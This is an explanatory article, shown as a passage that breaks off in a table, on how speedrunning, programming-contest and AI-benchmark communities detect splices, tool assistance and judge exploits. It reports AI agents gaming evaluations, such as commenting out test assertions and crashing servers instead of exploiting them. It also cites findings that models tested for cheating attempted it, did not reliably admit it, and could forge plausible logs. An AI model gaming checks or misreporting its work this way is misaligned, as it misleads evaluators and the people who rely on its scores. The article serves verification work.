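# How competitive communities verify records, and what changes when AI agents submit them

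## What is being verified when someone claims a record?

Record verification means deciding whether a claimed best performance belongs on a public ranking. Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, verify one another's times. Organisers of programming contests verify code, and AI researchers verify scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. In each case, people submit results over the internet, and someone who did not see them produced has to decide whether to believe them. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents began submitting results too. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it write code, execute commands and work through many steps without a person directing each one.

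Suppose a website ranks programs by how fast they sort a large table of numbers on a graphics chip. An AI agent uploads a program that gives correct answers and appears to run seven times faster than the program in second place. A volunteer who helps run the site has to decide whether the entry stays, but can't tell from the score alone whether it uses a better method or exploits a flaw in the timing. In July 2026 the AI agent Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, described a real entry with the same sevenfold lead, which had done its work before the timer started.

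A record is a claimed best performance on a fixed task under published rules. A submission is the claimed score together with the evidence or code the sender provides to support it. The judge is the program that scores a submission, and a reviewer is a person who rules on one. On the sorting site, the judge ran the agent's program, timed it and checked its answers, and the volunteer was the reviewer.

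In AI testing, a harness is the software around a model or a task that supplies tools, runs the attempt and collects the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the output, from an agent harness, which enables a model to act. A score for "an agent" is a score for the model and its agent harness together. The organiser normally controls the evaluation harness, while the entrant often writes the agent harness, so a reviewer can have good reason to trust the grading but know little about the system that produced the output.

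### Four questions

A reviewer who accepts a record accepts an answer to each of these:

1. Did the performance happen?
2. Did the entrant produce it by permitted means?
3. Does the score measure the intended task?
4. Is the submitter who they say they are?

Verifying a record requires evidence that the performance happened. Speedrun.com, which hosts leaderboards for many games, usually relies on video. Its *Site Rules* define the official time as the time between the starting and ending conditions in the video, regardless of what the runner's own timer shows. Verification is easier, at least in principle, in a contest that takes code, because the organiser can run the code and check whether it produces the claimed score.

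Each ranking sets its own rules on which methods are allowed, so an accusation of cheating has to be judged against the rules that applied. Speedrun.com bans save-states (snapshots of a game that the player can return to), frame advance (stepping through the game one image at a time) and outside tools that alter the game's memory, though individual communities may make some exceptions. TASVideos, an archive of tool-assisted speedruns, accepts runs made with such tools and reviews them under its own rules. Contests also have to decide what AI help to allow. Under its *Code of Conduct & Rules*, ML Marathon, a machine-learning competition at the University of Wisconsin, allows and expects entrants to use coding agents, provided that they check the output and name the tools and models they used.

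A score can measure the wrong thing even when the performance is real and the tools are legal. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report on tests at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some tasks required a model to attack a server through a particular vulnerability, but models sometimes got credit for crashing the server with a generic attack instead. Hamin and Edelman define cheating on an evaluation as exploiting the gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

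Verifying identity is partly a matter of controlling accounts. Speedrun.com allows each user only one and bans impersonation. Under the *Official Competition Rules* of the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 contest for AI agents, anyone with several identities risks immediate disqualification. With AI systems, verifiers also need to know which system earned the score. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by the votes of people who compare their answers. LMArena then stated, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised for human preference. The case is less clear than the title of heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* suggests, since the article also reports that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word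 "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta left out that the results belonged to a different model from the one the public could download.

### Splices, tool assistance and judge exploits

A splice is a join between pieces of different attempts that someone presents as one continuous attempt. In 2017 Badabun, a Spanish-language YouTube channel, posted an exceptionally fast run of *Super Mario Bros.* Its makers, as Yoo and Kim recount in *Tracer* (2025), had edited it together from segments of other players' runs. Every jump in the video took place at some point, but nobody ever played the run, so the answer to "did the performance happen?" is no. (Since the jumps belonged to other people, the video gave a false answer about identity as well.)

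Tool assistance is help from software or hardware that the category forbids or requires entrants to declare. Slowed play, macros, a chess engine and stored answers all count. Schmooey, a respected *Guitar Hero* player who had received nearly $3,000 in community bounties, used a program to slow some songs down, recorded himself playing at that speed and then sped the footage back up. In some of the videos he really was playing, but slower than he claimed, so those videos fail because of how he made them.

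A judge exploit earns its score through a flaw in the scoring program instead of by doing the task. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents repair bugs in real software and a judge then runs tests on the repaired code. Hamin and Edelman found agents that passed by commenting out assertion checks, the lines that raise an error when some condition does not hold. The judge recorded a pass even though the bug might still be there. Researchers use the wider term "reward hacking" when an AI system raises its measured score in any way the designers did not intend, including by finding the answers online. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reserves "cheating" for entrants who alter the benchmark or slip their agent task-specific information.

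The sorting program could have gone wrong in more than one of these ways. If its author stored the answers in the file, that would be tool assistance. Sorting before the clock started would be a judge exploit. The program might also be honest, in which case a reviewer who rejected it as cheating would have made a false positive.

### From published rules to removal

Verification starts with the rules, which are set before anyone submits. Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* require each category to specify where timing starts and ends. Organisers also decide what evidence entrants must provide. A clear video is enough for an ordinary speedrun, but for highly competitive times a game's moderators, who review runs and look after its leaderboard, may ask for more, such as a long recording of many attempts. In Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in spring 2026 to train the best language model within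 tight limits on size and computing time, entrants submitted the model weights, the code, a training log, a script to run everything and a short write-up. For Terminal-Bench, entrants submit a trajectory, the step-by-step log of what an agent read, wrote and executed, for every attempt that passes.

The organiser may then be able to repeat the performance, through input replay or reproduction. Input replay means running a recorded list of inputs through the same deterministic program, which always produces the same result from the same inputs. Yoo and Kim name *Doom* and *TrackMania* as games with built-in input recording, but for most games players record only picture and sound, so reviewers can't replay the inputs. Reproduction means running submitted code again on machines the organiser controls. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that staff did this for every entry on the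 contest's record leaderboard.

A reviewer then checks the run. The checklist in the *Verification Guidelines* of Speed Demos Archive, another speedrunning site, includes breaks in continuity, cheat codes, non-standard controllers and signs of splicing. Speedrun.com expects moderators to watch runs with top times in full but lets them sample short stretches of less notable ones. A run can fail because the community feels it needs further proof, and moderators do not have to show that anybody cheated.

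Organisers sometimes list a record before they finish checking it. According to Mintlify's *Record submissions*, a guide to the Parameter Golf rules, OpenAI would verify top entries over time and could disqualify a result at any point if nobody could reproduce it. Challenges can also come much later. Yoo and Kim mention a heavily spliced *Diablo* run that experts on the game exposed fifteen years after its submission. If a challenge succeeds, the organiser removes the entry. Some organisers will also reconsider their own decisions. In Pointercrate's *Submitting a Record*, the volunteers behind a ranking for the game *Geometry Dash* invite players to contact them if they think a rejection was wrong or have more evidence.

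### How AI enters

A person may submit work they made with AI. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp described using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write a program 232 times faster than the baseline in a contest run by GPU MODE, a community for people who program graphics chips. Such a large speedup is evidently not proof of cheating, though a baseline is much easier to beat than second place. GPU MODE supplies a command-line tool that lets an agent test, time and submit a program directly, so the person's share of the work can become very small. One response is to make that share part of the rules. SyFI (2026), a winning team in a contest for graphics-chip programs at the MLSys 2026 conference, explained that each track had two modes, which differed in how much the human did.

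An agent may also submit by itself. During Parameter Golf, an agent named Aiden read research papers and other entrants' code, ran experiments, and opened public pull requests (proposals to add code to a shared project) when a finding passed its internal checks. Jiang (2026) reported in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that Aiden set seven of the contest's 47 accepted records, while the most successful human set three. Jiang runs Weco, the company that built Aiden. OpenAI's contest terms prohibited submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means" and required participants to be legal residents of an eligible territory and at least eighteen years old. The ban on automated submissions reads like stock wording from prize draws, and OpenAI evidently did not apply it to Aiden's entries. It is still unclear who the entrant was, since it could be the agent, the account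 holder or Weco.

A company may also submit an agent to get it ranked. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes its leaderboard as a source of credibility for developers and a help to users choosing an agent. The company then has a commercial interest in the result, and the agent being tested is a product it can tune to the test.

### Intent, rankings and bans

QuantFlow, a company with an agent on the Terminal-Bench list, uploaded the tests for each task along with its agent. QuantFlow said this was an accident of how it had adapted its code. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. Both decisions make sense. Access to the tests gives an agent an advantage whether or not anyone intended it, so a list that compares entries on equal terms cannot keep the entry. The company's explanation does matter, however, in deciding whether to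 ban it permanently.

NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, gives the same reasoning in its *Background* to CAISI's work on cheating. The validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. NIST also argues that counting solutions that exploit loopholes is unfair because it penalizes models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

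Pointercrate uses two standards of proof. Under the guidelines in its *Video Content*, reviewers may reject a record on high suspicion alone, but they ban a player only on conclusive evidence. That seems right, since a wrongly rejected record loses the player one listing, and they can return with better footage, while a wrongly banned player loses a good deal more. Even a harmless motive may not prevent a ban. Speedrun.com warns that people who submit fake runs to "test" its moderators will probably lose their accounts.

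Intent is harder still to establish when an AI agent did the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably report the behaviour when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. If a ranking removed scores only for deliberate cheating, its reviewers would have to guess what went on inside the model. They can avoid this by judging only whether the score is valid. A ban, by contrast, has to apply to a person or a company, and reviewers can at least investigate what they knew.

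### The cost of checking

Agents make submissions easy to produce. OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using agents. OpenAI reported that hundreds sometimes arrived in a day. Its staff could not inspect every one by hand and still keep the leaderboard current, so they built an AI tool to pick out entries for human review.

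Checking may continue to take a lot of time, though much depends on what is in doubt. Rerunning code takes mostly machine time. According to Mintlify's guide, a record entry is limited to ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation on a machine with eight H100 graphics chips. If all 2,000 submissions had kept to those limits, one such machine could have rerun each of them once in about 28 days. Reading takes people's time, about 1,000 hours for all 2,000 submissions if we assume half an hour each, and it is often how a reviewer notices that a reproducible score measures the wrong thing. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that staff could not feasibly have read every transcript from its own tests, so they used language models to help. Yoo and Kim concede that examining speedrun videos also remains labour-intensive, even with their structured method.

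Agents that can produce submissions with little effort don't have to submit many. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days, but by Jiang's figures 28% of its submissions reached the leaderboard, which implies only about 25 pull requests. Weco had built the agent to discard most of its results before anyone else saw them, work that otherwise falls to reviewers.

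## How do speedrunners detect a spliced run?

Reviewers look for details that don't match across a possible cut. Someone splicing a run can cut where the picture matches on both sides, but for the splice to be seamless, the position in the music and animations, the life and item counts, and the random number sequence would also have to match. Two attempts rarely agree on all of these at the same moment.

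### Sound, darkness and animation

A splice can show up in a run's audio because music and background noise are hard to join cleanly. Reviewers can open the soundtrack as a spectrogram, a picture of which pitches are present at each moment. Steady sound appears as long bands, and a cut can appear as a sharp edge where the bands break off or jump. Yoo and Kim also list sudden changes in background noise and echo as signs of a cut. In *Run verification guide*, 44100hz tells the moderators of one game to listen for clicks, pops and skips, but warns that brief hang-ups on consoles are normal.

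A runner can get round this test by cutting during silence, preferably while the screen is dark. In the Speedrun.com thread *Possible splicing*, a user complained that their game went black after every level, which made splicing easy. But consoles usually take a consistent time to load, so a reviewer can count the dark frames and compare the number with that in an honest run. Users in another thread, *Spliced run discovery?*, suggested that this count and flaws in the audio had exposed a *Super Mario 64* player who cut only when the screen had faded to solid black or white. The count is less useful on a PC, where loading times depend on the machine.

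Reviewers can look for splices by checking a run against the game's fixed timing. Creatures in *Super Mario 64* blink on an exact schedule, as Yoo and Kim note, so a cut can make them blink at the wrong time. The platform game *Jump King* advances in fixed ticks, so its timer can't show a value between two of them.

Counters are even easier to follow. In the game that 44100hz moderates, a player normally starts with no tokens and four lives, and neither number should change between levels without a reason. Errors in the score helped expose Badabun's fake *Super Mario Bros.* run.

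A careful forger can get past many of these checks. In *various cheating methods in the speedrun community*, tonic (2014) pointed out that cheaters can also count the frames of a transition, and that good editing software can join audio without leaving a mark on the spectrogram. tonic thought many of the people caught had grown tired of failing and spliced a run together quickly. If so, simple tests are less effective than the known cases suggest.

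### The Diablo run of 2009

*Diablo* is a role-playing game in which the player descends through 16 dungeon levels, laid out at random for each new game. In February 2009, Speed Demos Archive (SDA) published a run by Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, that finished it in 3 minutes 12 seconds. The run was openly segmented, meaning that Groobo played it in 27 parts and could repeat each part until it went well. Enhasa (2009) announced it with delight in *News from January through March, 2009*, since Groobo's previous time was 6:07 in 40 segments.

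*Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, by Cecil and Brown, reports that SDA's reviewers had mainly discussed the video's quality and raised no concerns. Allan Cecil leads TASBot, a community for tool-assisted speedruns. In January 2024 a *Diablo* runner asked him to help make a tool-assisted run of the game, and the team that formed around the project used Groobo's route as its model. The team noticed things in the video that they could not explain and began to study the game's code.

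When a player starts a new game, *Diablo* reads the computer's clock and takes the number of seconds since 1 January 1970 as its seed, the starting value for its random numbers. A formula then turns each number into the next:

next = (22,695,477 × current + 1) mod 2³²

Here "mod 2³²" means keeping only the remainder after division by 2³², about 4.3 billion. The program reads the upper half of that range as negative numbers. It takes 16 consecutive results, drops any minus signs, and stores them in the save file as the seeds of the 16 levels. A level's seed fixes its layout and the monsters and items the player finds on a first visit, so reloading a saved game can't produce a better layout. The program accepts dates from 1970 to the end of 2038, which allows 2,177,452,800 different games, one for each second.

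Anyone can repeat part of the test with the seeds that Cecil and Brown list. Level 7 in the video has the seed 894,816,128. The formula turns this into 2,734,486,913, which the program interprets as −1,560,480,383. Dropping the minus sign gives the seed of level 8 in the video, so the two levels could belong to one game. Level 1 has the seed 1,342,003,104. In the same game, level 2 would have the seed 778,429,471 or 778,429,473 (both are possible because dropping the sign loses information). But level 2 in the video has the seed 755,133,500, so it came from a different game.

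To find these seeds, the team assembled stills from the video into partial maps and had a program generate levels until one matched, then used the positions of monsters and objects to help identify the game. The team also searched for any single game with stairs as close together as in the video: seven tiles apart on levels 1 to 4, five on levels 5 to 8 and three on level 9. The search took several weeks and covered every possible seed, including those for dates that the game rejects. No seed produced the sequence. Because the search was exhaustive, nobody had to judge how much luck was plausible.

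The team matched 13 of the 16 levels exactly and level 9 in part. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game, so the video used footage from at least 13 games, all started between 22 and 24 December 2008. Two candidates fitted the visible tiles of level 16. The team first picked the wrong one and corrected the mistake while recreating the final fight.

Splicing doesn't explain everything on level 9. Only two seeds put the monsters where they stand in the video, and they correspond to dates in 2056 and 2074, which the game can't use. Neither seed makes a monster drop Naj's Puzzler, the item Groobo collects there. The team found no exact match for levels 3 and 4. Groobo picks up equipment only on these three levels, which suggests that he altered the game to get it, though the team could not establish how.

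### What a viewer could have noticed

Some of the evidence is visible in the video without any search. Groobo picks up a ring at 1:08, but it is missing when he opens his inventory at 1:30 and back again at 1:55.

The quests are also inconsistent. *Diablo* sorts its quests into groups and switches off one from each group at the start of a game. The well in town is clean in the video, so the quest about the poisoned water supply must be off, but the game that supplied level 2 had it switched on. Two quests from another group are both absent, although the game should have removed only one. Most of the levels came from games with the quest Ogden's Sign, which walls off the stairs to level 5, but in the video those stairs are open. That quest slows a player down, so a splicer has a reason to take level 4 from a game without it.

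The opening screens came from different versions of the game. The title screen shows the copyright dates 1996–2001, which belong to version 1.09, but seven seconds later the main menu shows version 1.00. Near the end, Groobo uses a bug that makes a character with negative health invulnerable, and Blizzard, the game's maker, had removed that bug by version 1.07. As Destructoid observed, evidence of several versions isn't hard to find for someone who knows the game well. But this evidence is weaker than the seeds, because the glitches in the run all work in versions 1.03 to 1.05. Groobo might have played the whole run on one of those versions and taken only the opening screens from others.

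Missing frames were harder to interpret. At 1:28 the character turns around in two frames, although the turn takes three in the game. But the software that compressed the video may have dropped or repeated frames, so one missing frame is weak evidence of a splice. The shop scene is stronger evidence, because the music skips and the stock changes without the steps needed to change it. Groobo said he had saved and reloaded to refresh the stock, and had cut a single-frame menu input. At the game's 20 frames per second, three such cuts would remove 0.15 seconds. The team recreated the scene, asked SDA to compare the two versions, and concluded that at least 1.7 seconds of play was missing. That is less than 1% of the run, but SDA timed the run from the video, so the cuts also shortened the official time.

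The team added the final fight to its investigation late. From the character's mana gauge (the supply of magic), it estimated that Groobo's sorcerer was at level 12. A sorcerer at that level would need at least 19 fireballs to kill the final boss, even if every one hit for maximum damage, and Groobo used exactly 19. The team then recreated the fight from the same level seed, which should have made the monsters behave as they did in the video, but after 1.5 seconds they began to act differently. The two fights matched only after the team raised the fireball's damage from 38–91 points to 78–129, the damage a level 26 character would do. Groobo said that he had used a program for editing characters, but only for research and never in the recorded segments.

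Groobo's total time was possible in a single valid game of *Diablo*. The team's own tool-assisted run was slightly faster, at 3:10.92 under SDA's 2009 timing rules. A reviewer who checked only whether the time was possible would have had no reason to reject his run.

### Groobo's reply

The team had tried to reach Groobo without success, and he answered only in August 2024, after a journalist contacted him. He wrote that his run was "a segmented/spliced run", that he had never presented it as anything else, and that it was explicitly described that way on SDA's page. He has a point about the cuts, since the page listed 27 segments and SDA's rules at the time let runners retry a segment as often as they liked.

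Cecil and Brown answer that a retry has to continue the same game. Groobo confirmed to the team that he had used a separate save file for each floor or segment, so he was choosing the best levels from many games. The old rules only implied that this was wrong, by listing inconsistencies in health as a possible reason to take a run down, which makes sense only if segments have to connect. Speed Demos Archive's *Rules* now require continuity in things like inventory and experience, and allow differences only where the player gains nothing from them. Cecil and Brown accept that Groobo may not have acted maliciously, but his defence does not explain level 9, the missing 1.7 seconds or the strength of the fireballs.

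SDA removed all his *Diablo* runs on 10 September 2024, about fifteen and a half years after it published this one, and offered to reverse the decision if he could provide concrete evidence. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of Diablo* still lists his time but marks the record as inactive. Some players had doubted the run for years, but according to Destructoid, proving anything would have taken more work than people were willing to put into an old record. Cecil said in PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15-year world record was fake* that the run had ended interest in the category because nobody could get near its time.

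### Recordings passed off as live

A run streamed live can still be spliced, because a stream carries whatever video the player's computer sends. In 2022 Mekarazium streamed from home to Summer Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning marathon. PC Gamer's *Speedrunner banned from charity event after faking world-record Metal Gear run* reports that viewers had donated $25,000 to see him play Blade Wolf, an add-on to *Metal Gear Rising: Revengeance*. He appeared to finish in 6:55, beating his own record of 7:20, but he was playing along to a video he had assembled from separate segments.

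Viewers compared this run with the main-game run he had just played, which gave them a recent sample of how he sounded when he really played. According to PCGamesN's *GDQ bans runner who faked Metal Gear: Revengeance world record*, the Blade Wolf run had almost no keyboard sounds, and at one point the game's camera kept turning after he seemed to take his right hand off the mouse. Mekarazium said he had been moving the mouse with his left hand. Kotaku Australia noted that the checkpoints didn't quite line up either. He then admitted the deception to the organisers, who removed his runs and banned him. Without the admission, the missing keyboard sounds and the hand movement would probably not have settled the matter.

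On 26 December 2023 a runner called Jadiwi streamed a Pokémon Red run of 1:43:52, eleven seconds faster than the record for finishing the game without glitches. Automaton's *Behind the Pokemon Red World Record Speedrun cheating scandal* (2024) reports that he stood to collect up to $8,500 in community bounties, all of which required a live performance. During the stream a moderator asked him in the chat to reset his emulator (the program that imitates the console), which would have shown that the video was live. He did not respond, and later said he had not seen the message in time.

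The moderators then examined his timer. Speedrunners' timing programs store a player's best time for each section of a game and add these times up. Jadiwi's total fell by 30 seconds, from 1:41:24 to 1:40:54, in the 50 minutes between his tenth stream and the record stream. Top runners agreed that nobody could improve so much in that time. Jadiwi explained that he was at his parents' house, using a different computer, and had loaded an old timer file by mistake. From this, the moderators concluded that he had played the record run before he travelled. The timer had also shifted by a couple of pixels on the screen, after staying in the same position through the first ten streams. The moderators gave this little weight by itself, which was reasonable because people often move windows.

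Jadiwi confessed to cheating in this run and others. TuckerLeRat (2024) told the community in *Any% Manipless (Monferno before Roark)* that Jadiwi had been a leaderboard moderator. Jadiwi therefore presumably knew what reviewers looked for. The moderation team apologised for not demanding stronger proof from him earlier.

### What communities ask for

Submission requirements vary considerably between games. Saradoc, in *Excessively Detailed Rules That Should Answer Any Question You Ever Had*, requires one continuous, unedited video but allows brief stream dropouts. A small leaderboard run by GKOOPZ no longer requires players to upload the game's own recording files, but it now requires audio and advises players to keep the files in case someone accuses them of cheating. Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* leave decisions about game audio to each game's moderators and discourage them from requiring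 an on-screen timer without a good reason.

Forgers have learned to fake the extra evidence too. In 2022 a player called EpicSeastar submitted spliced *Jump King* runs with a separate soundtrack of key presses and an altered on-screen display of the keys. He also filmed himself reacting with joy and surprise. Yoo and Kim report that irregular jumps and a jittering background gave him away.

| Evidence | What it helps to rule out | How someone can stage it |
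|---|---|---|
| Hand camera | A video with nobody playing, or a program pressing the buttons | Schmooey mimed *Guitar Hero* songs and combined the footage with faked play |
| Full session footage | A single perfect video with no failed attempts behind it | Jadiwi streamed a recording after ten earlier streams |
| Game audio | Cuts that leave music or sound effects out of step | A forger can cut in silence or rebuild the soundtrack |
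| Timer data | A run played earlier than the runner claims | A runner can load an old file or edit the current one |
| Input display | Movements that the buttons shown could not produce | EpicSeastar changed the display to fit his edited video |

Each item is fairly weak evidence alone, but together they are harder to fake because the forger has to make them agree. Vice's *Sex, Lies, And Video Inconsistencies* quotes investigators who could hear a runner's controller in many of his ordinary attempts but not in his record runs. In the one stretch where the sounds were audible, the gap between a button press and the movement on screen ranged from 1 to 17 frames, and sometimes the movement came first. The runner maintained that his runs were legitimate and offered to repeat them in front of several cameras.

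Requiring more evidence also makes more work for honest players. In the thread *Some rules straight up break the spirit of speedrunning*, a runner argued that moderators might recommend an input display but should never require one. Hand cameras had become less common by 2014, according to tonic, as people grew used to livestreams that didn't show the player. Yoo and Kim report that many communities now require a camera on the hands or face. The emulator reset that the Pokémon moderator asked for is less work than any of these, and it can't be done on request in a recording. But a runner can plausibly miss a chat message during a long run, so the request would work better if runners knew from the rules to expect one.

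Tirmazi (2025) calls provable verification of speedruns an open problem and describes the current methods as tedious and fallible. These methods include on-site observers, audio analysis and mathematical study of the game.

### Tracer's three domains

Yoo and Kim's *Tracer* framework sorts these checks into three domains by where the evidence comes from. The first, the physical world, covers the player's body and equipment. Professional players usually need 150 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, so repeated reactions within a millisecond suggest automation, as do more than ten separate finger movements at once. The second, the interface, covers everything between the player and the game, including controllers, screens and the recording. Reviewers check it for cuts and for sound that doesn't match the picture. The third, which Yoo and Kim call cyberspace, covers the state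 of the game, including its items, timers, quests and random numbers.

Mekarazium's hand is evidence from the physical world, Jadiwi's shifted timer from the interface, and Groobo's ring from the game state. Sorting the evidence this way is useful because a forger who hides the signs of tampering in one domain may overlook them in another. Yoo and Kim consider tampering with the game state the hardest to see directly, but think it gives the most clues once something looks wrong.

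*Tracer* is a guide for people to follow by hand, and it describes itself as unfinished. It has not been tested on a mixed set of honest and forged runs, so nobody knows what share of splices it would catch or how many honest players it would wrongly flag. Its main examples are cases in which the player confessed, disappeared without answering credible evidence, or lost a ruling by a respected authority, so they exclude forgeries that nobody has noticed.

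### Applying the tests to AI agents

The physical tests are useless when an AI agent submits the run. An agent has no hands to film, and a thousand keystrokes without a mistake would be normal for it. A long record of failed attempts is also weaker evidence when it comes from an agent, which can produce one overnight.

Tests of internal consistency do carry over, because each step in an agent's trajectory has to follow from the ones before it. If an agent opens a file that neither the task nor any earlier step supplied, the log has the same defect as a run in which a ring reappears in the inventory. If the log shows two versions of a program in what should be one uninterrupted session, a reviewer should question them, as with *Diablo*'s title screen and menu. If an entrant declares a random seed, a reviewer can check whether it could have produced the numbers in the log.

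A trajectory is mostly text, though, and a language model can write a plausible one much faster than a person can edit a video. Reviewers who have just the log can check only whether it is internally consistent, and a careful forger can make sure it is. Cecil's team could check more because it had worked out the game's code and could calculate what each level should have contained. To do the same for an AI submission, reviewers would need the entrant's code, inputs and seed.

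## How is undeclared tool assistance found, and what does replay prove?

If a game records the player's inputs, a reviewer can replay them instead of judging the run from its video. Replay catches most spliced runs, because inputs from different attempts rarely work when joined. It is much less useful against players who used forbidden tools, because their inputs still produce the result.

### Why the same inputs give the same result

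A console game advances in small steps, usually one for each picture it draws. At each step the program takes the machine's current state, meaning everything in its memory, together with the buttons the player is pressing, and calculates the next state:

next state = f(current state, buttons)

Here f stands for the game's code and the console that runs it. If two runs start in the same state and receive the same first input, they reach the same second state. The same holds for each later input, so the starting state and the list of inputs determine everything that happens. This includes events that look random to the player, because the game calculates its random numbers from the state.

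The argument fails if anything else can influence the game. *Diablo*, which takes its seed from the computer's clock, would produce different levels on each replay unless the replay also fixed the clock. TASVideos therefore accepts a new emulator only if the computer's clock and unrelated files have no effect on the game. A game loaded ten times from the same savestate must continue identically each time. Some games take their seed from the system time or whatever is in memory at power-on, and emulators commonly set those values to zero.

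The site also wants the file to hold the player's inputs rather than video frames or processor states, which are easy to tamper with. A forger can edit inputs too, but to fake a faster time they would have to find inputs that actually achieve it in the game, and the result would be a genuine tool-assisted run.

### What TASVideos checks

TASVideos lets authors use slow motion and savestates while making a run, so it mainly has to establish that the finished run works. Authors must use an official release of an accepted emulator and an unmodified copy of the game, and must list any settings that affect playback. Volunteer "reviewers" can test the file and look for possible improvements, but a "judge" makes the decision and writes a note explaining it. In its description of these roles, TASVideos says its "biggest unbreakable rule" is that a file must play correctly from beginning to end for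 multiple users. The site rejects a file that fails on an official emulator release, without having to determine whether the author was dishonest or careless.

The starting state needs as much care as the inputs. Most runs begin at power-on, but some begin from SaveRAM, the cartridge memory that holds saved games, which an author could have filled with unearned items. For these runs, TASVideos requires a verification movie, a second input file that starts at power-on and creates exactly the save the run uses. The verification movie can be slow and clumsy, since it only has to show that the game itself can produce the save.

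A replay in an emulator repeats any mistake in that emulator. TASVideos bans tricks that depend on emulator bugs, and if it has already published a run with one, a slower run that avoids the bug will replace it. Playing the inputs on a real console is a more direct check. A replay device plugs into the controller port and supplies the next input each time the console reads the controller. TASVideos explains that if the run finishes, all its tricks are possible in the real game. The site doesn't require this test, but people have done it on consoles from the Atari 2600 to the Nintendo 64.

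A failed console playback is much weaker evidence, because it can have innocent causes. Emulators usually save one input per frame, but a game on the NES, Nintendo's 1980s console, may read the controller several times per frame. A playback device that sent a new input at every reading would soon run ahead of the game, so many devices repeat the same input for about 8 milliseconds after the first reading. Playback is harder on the Nintendo 64, because its games sometimes take too long to draw a frame, and most keep reading the controller while they wait. Emulators often get the length of these delays wrong, which puts the inputs out of step. The TASVideos guide lists only three games known to work: *Super Mario 64*, *Mario Kart 64* and *Mortal Kombat 3*.

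The console may also start in a different state from the emulator. Alyosha, an emulator programmer, reported on the TASVideos forum that a *Marble Madness* run and two *Monopoly* runs played correctly on a real NES only after its memory was cleared. In another thread, *Console De-Verified*, he wrote that problems from leftover values in memory are not exceptionally rare on the NES.

None of these checks reveals who chose the inputs. TASVideos bans people who submit other authors' work, but a stolen file replays just as well as the original. This mostly affects who gets credit on a site that allows tools, but on a leaderboard for unassisted players, a run made with tools can pass every replay.

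### The Trackmania investigation

The racing game *Trackmania* had this weakness. Its replay files contain only inputs, and the game is fully deterministic, as a forum user explained in *Trackmania Nations/United are now internally TASable*. Players could set a record by uploading a file without video, according to PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers*. Someone could therefore slow the game down with outside software, steer more precisely than they could at full speed, and upload a file that replayed perfectly. The file didn't show the slowdown directly because its inputs follow game time, not real time.

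In 2021 Wirtual, a YouTuber and *Trackmania* player, and donadigo, whose program TMInterface lets people make tool-assisted *Trackmania* runs, looked for an indirect sign. They extracted the inputs from replay files and counted "spikes per second", roughly the number of times a player tapped the controls in each second of the game. Slowing the game raises this number:

taps per game second = taps per real second ÷ game speed

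A player who taps six times a second would appear to tap 15 times a second if the game ran at 40% speed, but only 7.5 times at 80%. The measure should therefore expose heavy slowdown more easily than mild slowdown.

A fast tapping rate might also be a player's normal style, so the investigators compared runs by the same player. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games* reports that the runs Riolu, a popular streamer, made offline and then submitted had an unnaturally high number of spikes compared with his live play. This comparison is stronger evidence than a single limit for all players, but it can't rule out a difference in equipment. The investigators acknowledged that they lacked the resources to study hardware and software delays, though they did not think these changed the outcome.

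Confessions then supported the method. A top player, techno, admitted playing at 40% to 80% speed. He wrote that he could barely compete with Riolu and lacked evidence against him, so he had "tried to beat him with his own methods". Two other players confessed to slowing the game, according to GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?*. The investigators could now compare suspicious runs with runs they knew had been slowed. But GGRecon pointed out that these confessions didn't prove that Riolu or anyone else had cheated. Riolu had not responded when Rock Paper Shotgun published its article.

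The game's developer, Nadeo, had kept enough data to check many more records. On 13 July 2021 its head, Florent Castelnérac, announced that the studio had run a detector on 400,000 records from the previous 15 years. PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters* reports that ten accounts held most of the cheated records, and that Castelnérac said more than 99% of records were fair. If that figure was right, fewer than 4,000 were cheated. But any cheated run the detector missed would have counted as fair, and because he did not disclose how it worked, outsiders couldn't estimate how many slowed runs it missed or how many honest runs it flagged. Even so, Nadeo could search the whole archive at once, while Cecil's team needed weeks to search for the levels in a single *Diablo* video.

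### Code that keeps no trace of its author

A *Trackmania* replay file at least records what the player did, but a program submitted to a contest contains only the finished code, which may look the same whether the contestant wrote it or copied it from a chatbot.

Organisers can guard against undeclared assistance by controlling the venue. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *FAIR* that organisers of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics search contestants before entry and have them work on local networks without internet access. Online contests take place in homes and on campuses, so their organisers depend on written rules.

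Codeforces, the largest online platform, still uses the approach that its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, set out in September 2024. His *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* banned contestants from giving all or part of a problem to an AI system to obtain a solution. AtCoder, a Japanese platform, has stricter rules for its algorithm contests, written to fit the AI systems of October 2025. In August 2026 it also banned most AI use in its short heuristic contests, where contestants improve approximate solutions step by step.

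| Contest | Translating the problem | AI code completion | Finding errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rounds | Direct translation only | Syntax and minor suggestions | Banned |
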